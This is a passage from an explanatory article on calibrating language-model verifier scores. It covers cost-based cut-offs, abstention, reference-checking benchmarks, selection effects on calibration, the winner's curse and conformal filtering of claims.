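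The classic argument for coherence is that incoherent probabilities can lead to a guaranteed loss. Someone who treated Vera's eclipse scores as fair prices would pay £0.86 for a bet that returns £1 if such an eclipse is possible, and £0.48 for one that returns £1 if it is impossible. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so this person loses £0.34 either way.

The same is true of accuracy. Lowering both scores by 0.17, to 0.69 and 0.31, makes them sum to 1 and reduces the total squared error by 0.058, whichever statement is true. But Vera's higher score, now 0.69, still goes to the false statement about eclipses.

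Incoherence can also reveal grouping loss. In the example with ten claims, the statements that score 0.7 are true half the time if their negation also scores 0.7, and always true if their negation scores 0.3. Measuring calibration alone would miss this difference. Averaging each score with 1 minus the score of the negation makes every pair coherent and lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.186. However, the new scores are no longer calibrated, because every statement that still scores 0.7 is true.

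Scores that match observed frequencies are enough for a user who keeps the wording fixed, stays within one population and never compares related statements. A user who might submit both "X is possible" and "X is impossible" also needs coherent scores, because a calibrated verifier might accept both.

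## Scores at work: filtering, abstaining and combining

Whether a verifier's scores are good enough depends on what a user does with them.

| Use | What the scores need |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several candidates | Discrimination, especially among the highest scores |
| Accepting or rejecting at a fixed cut-off | Calibration near the cut-off |
| Estimating how many accepted statements are false | Calibration on average over the accepted statements |
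| Finding the chance that several statements are all true | Calibration, plus knowledge of how the statements depend on one another |

With a cut-off of 0.9, the user rejects a statement with a 20 per cent chance of being true whether it scores 0.1 or 0.6. The user can estimate the number of false statements among those accepted by adding up 1 − s for each one, where s is the statement's score. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in this sum.

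### Deriving the cut-off from costs

Let a be the cost of accepting a false statement and r the cost of rejecting a true one. If s is the probability that the statement is true, accepting it costs (1 − s)a on average and rejecting it costs sr. Accepting is cheaper when

s > a / (a + r)

The cut-off is 0.9 if a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, and 0.5 if the two are equally bad.

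Miscalibration adds cost only when it changes the decision to accept or reject a statement. Suppose accepting a false statement costs £9 and rejecting a true one costs £1, so that accepting is cheaper only when the probability of truth is above 0.9. A user who trusts the scores will accept statements scored 0.92. If only 80 per cent of those statements are true, accepting one costs £1.80 on average (0.2 × £9), while rejecting it would cost £0.80 (0.8 × £1). An error of the same size at a score of 0.5 adds no cost, because the user would reject those statements anyway.

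Many systems can also abstain and pass the statement to a person. If a review costs c and the reviewer is always right, the user should accept when (1 − s)a is less than c, reject when sr is less than c, and ask for a review otherwise. With the same costs and reviews at £0.30, the user should accept scores above 0.967, reject those below 0.3 and send the rest for review. The scores then have to be calibrated near both cut-offs. A review that costs more than ar / (a + r), here £0.90, is never worthwhile.

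### Vera as a filter

In an early trial of filtering, Liu and colleagues had a language model write commonsense statements relevant to a question, kept those that Vera scored above 0.5, and gave them to another model, UnifiedQA, to answer the question. UnifiedQA's accuracy was 60.45 per cent with no added statements, 67.44 with unfiltered statements from GPT-3, and 70.67 with filtered ones. With statements from a smaller generator, Rainier, filtering raised accuracy from 61.78 to 64.88 per cent. Filtering helped on every benchmark in the trial, though the models are now outdated.

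A cut-off of 0.5 is right if keeping a false statement does as much harm as discarding a true one. Liu and colleagues note that calibration would allow other cut-offs, but this trial used only one. Any score that put the same statements above the cut-off would have produced the same gain, so the trial is evidence of discrimination but provides little evidence about calibration.

Vera detected false statements with 91 per cent precision and 74 per cent recall on the 27 ChatGPT errors and their corrected versions. This works out as 22 flagged statements, 20 of them false. But half of the 54 statements were false. If only one in twenty had been false, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 34 per cent.

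### When false statements are rare

The same arithmetic dominates the checking of academic references. A reference is in effect a claim that a paper with a certain title, authors and venue exists. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested language models on 1,119 references, 606 of which were invented or had wrong details. For real submissions they assume that about 2 per cent of references are bad. With a base rate π, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the precision of a flag is

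dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

| Model | Bad references flagged | Valid references flagged | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% |

By the cost rule, acting on every flag from Gemini 2.5 Pro makes sense only if missing a bad reference is at least five times as bad as a false alarm. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it would have to be about 38 times as bad. Newer models may do better, but because bad references are rare, any verifier with a false-alarm rate of several per cent will still have limited precision.

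Acting only on confident flags would not work for DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3-235B. Both gave a median confidence of 0.95 to right verdicts and to wrong ones, and average confidence differed between right and wrong verdicts by 0.001 for DeepSeek and 0.008 for Qwen. About 63 per cent of DeepSeek's verdicts were right, so recalibration would move nearly all its scores to about 0.63. The scores would then be calibrated but no more useful for choosing which flags to check.

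Claude Opus 4.7's confidence was more informative than DeepSeek's. Leaving out each model's least confident tenth of verdicts lowered Claude's false-alarm rate from 15.4 to 9.8 per cent, but DeepSeek's only from 70.2 to 69.9 per cent.

Abstention worked best in a two-stage system. A rule-based program looked up each reference in bibliographic databases and passed those it couldn't settle to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could search further. Counting references still unsettled as flagged, the system caught 99 per cent of bad references and flagged 3.7 per cent of valid ones. If 2 per cent of references were bad, precision would be about 35 per cent. Kim and colleagues treat this result as an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

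### Two thresholds for abstaining

The fact-checking system *R2VC* retrieves passages from Wikipedia, generates 16 candidate verdicts on a claim, and scores each with a verifier. A second model, the calibrator, then estimates the probability that each verdict is right. The system picks the verdict with the highest probability, but returns "uncertain" if the verifier's score is below 0.55 or the probability is below 0.60. By the cost rule, a probability threshold of 0.60 suits a user who considers a wrong verdict 1.5 times as bad as withholding a right one.

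On FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia topics, removing the calibration step raised the Brier score from 0.083 to 0.161 and the ECE from 0.013 to 0.031. Accuracy fell from 84.7 to 77.5 per cent. The accuracy figures are hard to interpret as evidence about abstention because one of FEVER's three labels is "not enough information", and "uncertain" counts as the correct answer for claims with that label.

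The developers also examined 250 of the system's errors. Among these, confidence was highest when retrieval had failed, most often by returning passages about a different entity with a similar name. The verifier compares the claim only with the passages it receives, so a claim that closely matches the wrong passages can pass both thresholds.

### Scoring each claim in an answer

A single score for a long answer can't tell a user which sentences to trust. Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, split answers into short claims and score each one. The score combines the model's confidence in the claim with how often the claim recurs in repeated answers, and they then apply temperature or Platt scaling. Their best-looking result was for GPT-4o on trivia questions:

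| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer, uncorrected | 0.090 | 0.163 | 0.765 |
| Whole answer, temperature scaling | 0.096 | 0.165 | 0.765 |
| Claim-level | 0.006 | 0.208 | 0.623 |

The claim-level score had by far the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score and AUROC. Someone deciding which answers to accept would probably do better with the uncorrected score, though it can't distinguish between claims within an answer.

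The low ECE also didn't carry over to other questions or models. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the claim-level ECE for GPT-4o was 0.412, compared with 0.118 for temperature scaling. GPT-4o repeated the same false claims fluently, so neither its confidence nor the agreement between its answers exposed them. A method in which one model cross-examines another for contradictions had a lower ECE of 0.112. For Llama-3.1-8B on the trivia questions, the claim-level ECE was 0.200, compared with 0.046 for the uncorrected score.

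Abbasli and colleagues also measured selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence is high enough. They averaged the error rate among the answers given as coverage, the share of questions answered, increased. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia, the average was 0.523 both before and after temperature or Platt scaling, because neither method changed the order of the scores. Calibration helps a user choose the confidence threshold, but lowering the error rate at a given coverage requires scores that better separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

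### Combining scores

Suppose a question has four answer options, exactly one of which is true, and a verifier scores them 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The scores sum to 2, but coherent probabilities would sum to 1. A user with a cut-off of 0.8 would accept both top options, at least one of which must be false.

We can use Bayes' rule to account for only one option being true. If the options were independent before we learned this, the chance that option i is the only true one is proportional to sᵢ times (1 − sⱼ) for each other option, and therefore to the odds sᵢ / (1 − sᵢ). The four odds are 9, 9, 1/9 and 1/9. Dividing each by their sum gives about 0.49 for each top option and 0.006 for each of the others.

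Like Vera's multi-class loss, this calculation is unaffected by adding a constant to every logit, so an error from the wrong base rate does not change the result. The independence assumption is less safe, since one misreading of the question could raise the scores of several options together. The normalised scores need their own calibration test on labelled questions.

Dependence matters just as much when a user needs several statements to be true at once. If ten claims each have a 0.95 chance of being true, the expected number of false claims is 0.5, however the claims are related. But calibrated scores for the individual claims don't determine the chance that all ten are true, which is 0.60 if the claims are independent, 0.95 if they are always true or false together, and 0.50 if no two are ever false at the same time.

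When verifiers tend to miss the same errors, two verdicts of "valid" are weaker evidence than they appear. In *HALLMARK*, Qwen3-235B missed 14 per cent of the 606 bad references and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 9 per cent. If their errors had been independent, about 8 references would have escaped both models, but 30 did. Kim and colleagues found that models with similar false-alarm rates tended to agree most, so adding another model of the same type provides little new information.

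### How selection changes what a score means

Filtering by score alone preserves calibration. If 90 per cent of statements scored 0.9 are true, this remains so after a user discards everything below 0.8. A filter that uses other information may not preserve it. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, give the exact condition. Let A be 1 if a statement survives the filter and 0 if it doesn't. For a calibrated score,

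E[Y − S | A = 1, S] = Cov(Y − S, A | S) / P(A = 1 | S)

After filtering, the score stays calibrated only if true and false statements with the same score are equally likely to be kept. Suppose 70 of the 100 statements scored 0.7 are true, and an editor who likes surprising statements keeps half of the true ones and four fifths of the false ones. That leaves 35 true and 24 false, so only 59 per cent of the remaining statements are true.

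Whether a candidate is picked as the best of a group depends on the other candidates' scores as well as its own. Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard, and a verifier gives 0.8 to half of the candidate answers on each kind. The remaining candidates score higher on easy questions and lower on hard ones. Among candidates scored 0.8, 90 per cent are true on easy questions and 70 per cent on hard ones. The average is 80 per cent, so the score is calibrated overall.

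Now suppose a user picks the highest-scoring of ten candidates. On an easy question, the top score is 0.8 only if none of the ten scores higher, which happens about once in a thousand questions. On a hard question, the top score is nearly always 0.8. Almost every selected candidate with that score therefore comes from a hard question, and only 70 per cent of them are true. Selection exposes the verifier's grouping loss without changing the verifier.

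*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured a drop in accuracy at the same confidence level when a verifier's scores were used to select responses. When the 9-billion-parameter verifier gave single responses a confidence of 80 to 90 per cent, 92 per cent of them were correct, so it was slightly underconfident. When the highest-scoring of 32 responses was selected, only 78 per cent of the winners in that range were correct, so the verifier was now overconfident. Recalibrating with information about the selection rule brought confidence to within 2.7 percentage points of accuracy across 184 settings.

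A winner's score does keep its meaning if the candidates are independent draws from a single population. *HALLMARK* and *StartLux-Decision* don't test this case, but *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) gives an exact formula for it. With K candidates, the winner's accuracy is

Σ wₛ (Qₛᴷ − Qₛ₋₁ᴷ)

where wₛ is the share of candidates with score s that are correct, Qₛ is the chance that one candidate scores at most s, and Qₛ₋₁ is the same chance for the next lower score. As K grows, the accuracy approaches the share correct at the highest score. Suppose one candidate in a hundred gets the top score, and only 30 per cent of those are correct. Such rare candidates have little effect on AUROC, but with 500 candidates, at least one of them appears 99 per cent of the time and wins. A verifier can therefore have a high AUROC and still be a poor judge of the best of a large group.

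Noisy scores bring a further problem, often called the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses systems that measure several possible changes to themselves and keep the best. If the only errors are independent ones, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by an average of

(1 − h²) σκ

where h² is the share of the variation in measurements that is real, σ is their standard deviation, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables. With ten candidates, κ is about 1.54. If half the variation is noise and σ is 0.1, the winner looks better than it is by 0.077. A calibrated score avoids this error for independent candidates, because calibration already pulls extreme measurements back towards the average.

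Generating text until it scores highly is a harder test, because it can produce new kinds of false statement that the verifier wrongly scores highly. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) reports an experiment with verifiers of step-by-step reasoning in which the highest-scoring of n solutions was kept. For several of the scores, the accuracy of the chosen solution peaked at a small n, then fell as n grew. The base-rate correction can't fix this, because the false statements themselves have changed.

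The practical remedy is to fit the correction on statements that have already been through selection. *R2VC* does roughly this, fitting its calibrator to winning verdicts from groups of up to 12 candidates, although the finished system chooses from 16.

### Evidence from deployed systems

There is little published evidence from verifiers in everyday use. The ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference ran an automated reference checker on its submissions and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications. According to Kim and colleagues, the organisers reported a significant false-positive rate, which does not measure calibration.

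The most detailed figures come from Microsoft's search advertising, where a model scores how likely an ad is to be relevant to a search. The labels come from a relevance rubric, so the results apply to relevance rather than truth. Somani and colleagues measured the scores' calibration at the model's output and again after several filters, just before the auction that decides which ads appear.

| Point of measurement | ECE, region 1 | ECE, region 2 |
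|---|---|---|
| Model output | 1.6 points | 1.9 points |
| After filtering, original scores | 7.8 points | 8.1 points |
| After filtering, recalibrated scores | 3.1 points | 2.3 points |

The ECE calculation used 50 bins of 500 ads each, so chance alone could produce an ECE of up to about 1.8 points. The scores at the model's output were therefore close to indistinguishable from perfectly calibrated ones. Nearly all the later calibration error arose because, among ads with similar scores, the filters kept the less relevant ones.

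The correction was an isotonic regression fitted on about 500,000 labelled ads that had passed the filters. In a 20-day randomised trial, the system showed 3.1 per cent fewer ads in one region and 9.2 per cent fewer in the other. Users clicked on a larger share of the ads they saw, and revenue didn't change significantly. Both arms used the same filters and cut-offs, so this is unusually direct evidence that calibration at the point of use can improve decisions. No comparable figures seem to have been published for a deployed system that scores statements for truth.

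### Conformal filtering

A user who mainly wants to limit errors can choose a cut-off with a guarantee that doesn't require calibrated scores. Mohri and Hashimoto proposed such a method for language models' answers in 2024, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) and *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) both describe it. For an error rate of α = 0.1 and 99 labelled answers, it works as follows:

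1. Split each answer into claims, then score and label every claim.
2. For each answer, record the score of its highest-scoring false claim, or 0 if it has none.
3. Sort the 99 recorded numbers and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. With n answers, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Keep only the claims in a new answer that score above the cut-off.

The chance that every kept claim is true is then at least 90 per cent. If all 100 answers are exchangeable, the corresponding number for the new answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of being no higher than the cut-off, in which case the filter removes every false claim.

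This argument does not treat scores as probabilities. If every score were squared, for example, the filter would keep the same claims. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) makes the same point about imperfect scores, but warns that a filter can meet its guarantee while keeping very few claims. An empty answer contains no false claims, so even random scores can satisfy the guarantee if the cut-off is high enough. For the remaining answer to be useful, the scores must separate true claims from false ones well.

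*IntroConformal* (2026), which filters image descriptions, instead bounds the expected share of false claims among those kept. An answer with one false claim among the ten kept counts as a complete failure under Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee but as an error of 0.1 under this one.

The guarantees depend on several conditions:

- The labelled answers and the new one must be exchangeable. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) lists new phrasing and a change of language model among the things that can break this condition.
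- The error rate is an average over all answers. A 10 per cent rate overall could be 2 per cent on one topic and 18 per cent on another that is equally common. Cherian and colleagues extended the method in 2024 to give guarantees for chosen groups.
- The basic method judges claims one at a time, so it may keep a conclusion and delete the step that supports it. A later version keeps a claim only together with the claims it rests on, but *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) notes that this version needs to know the true logical links between claims, which may not be available.

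A filter can meet a limit on its average error rate and still accept claims that a cost-based cut-off would reject. Suppose it keeps 80 claims that each have a 0.98 chance of being true and 20 that each have a 0.6 chance. The expected error rate is 9.6 per cent, which meets a 10 per cent limit. But if a false acceptance costs £9 and a false rejection £1, accepting one of the weaker claims costs £3.60 on average, while rejecting it costs £0.60. The user needs calibrated scores to calculate these error rates and costs.

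Selection can invalidate a conformal guarantee as well as spoil calibration. In the reasoning experiment, *Certified by Abstention* set thresholds on ordinary solutions, then applied them to the highest-scoring of n candidates. The guarantee no longer applied, although errors rarely exceeded the limit because most runs accepted nothing. Setting the thresholds on solutions selected in the same way restored the guarantee, but with 32 candidates the filter then accepted at most 0.5 per cent of solutions on average in three of the four main settings.
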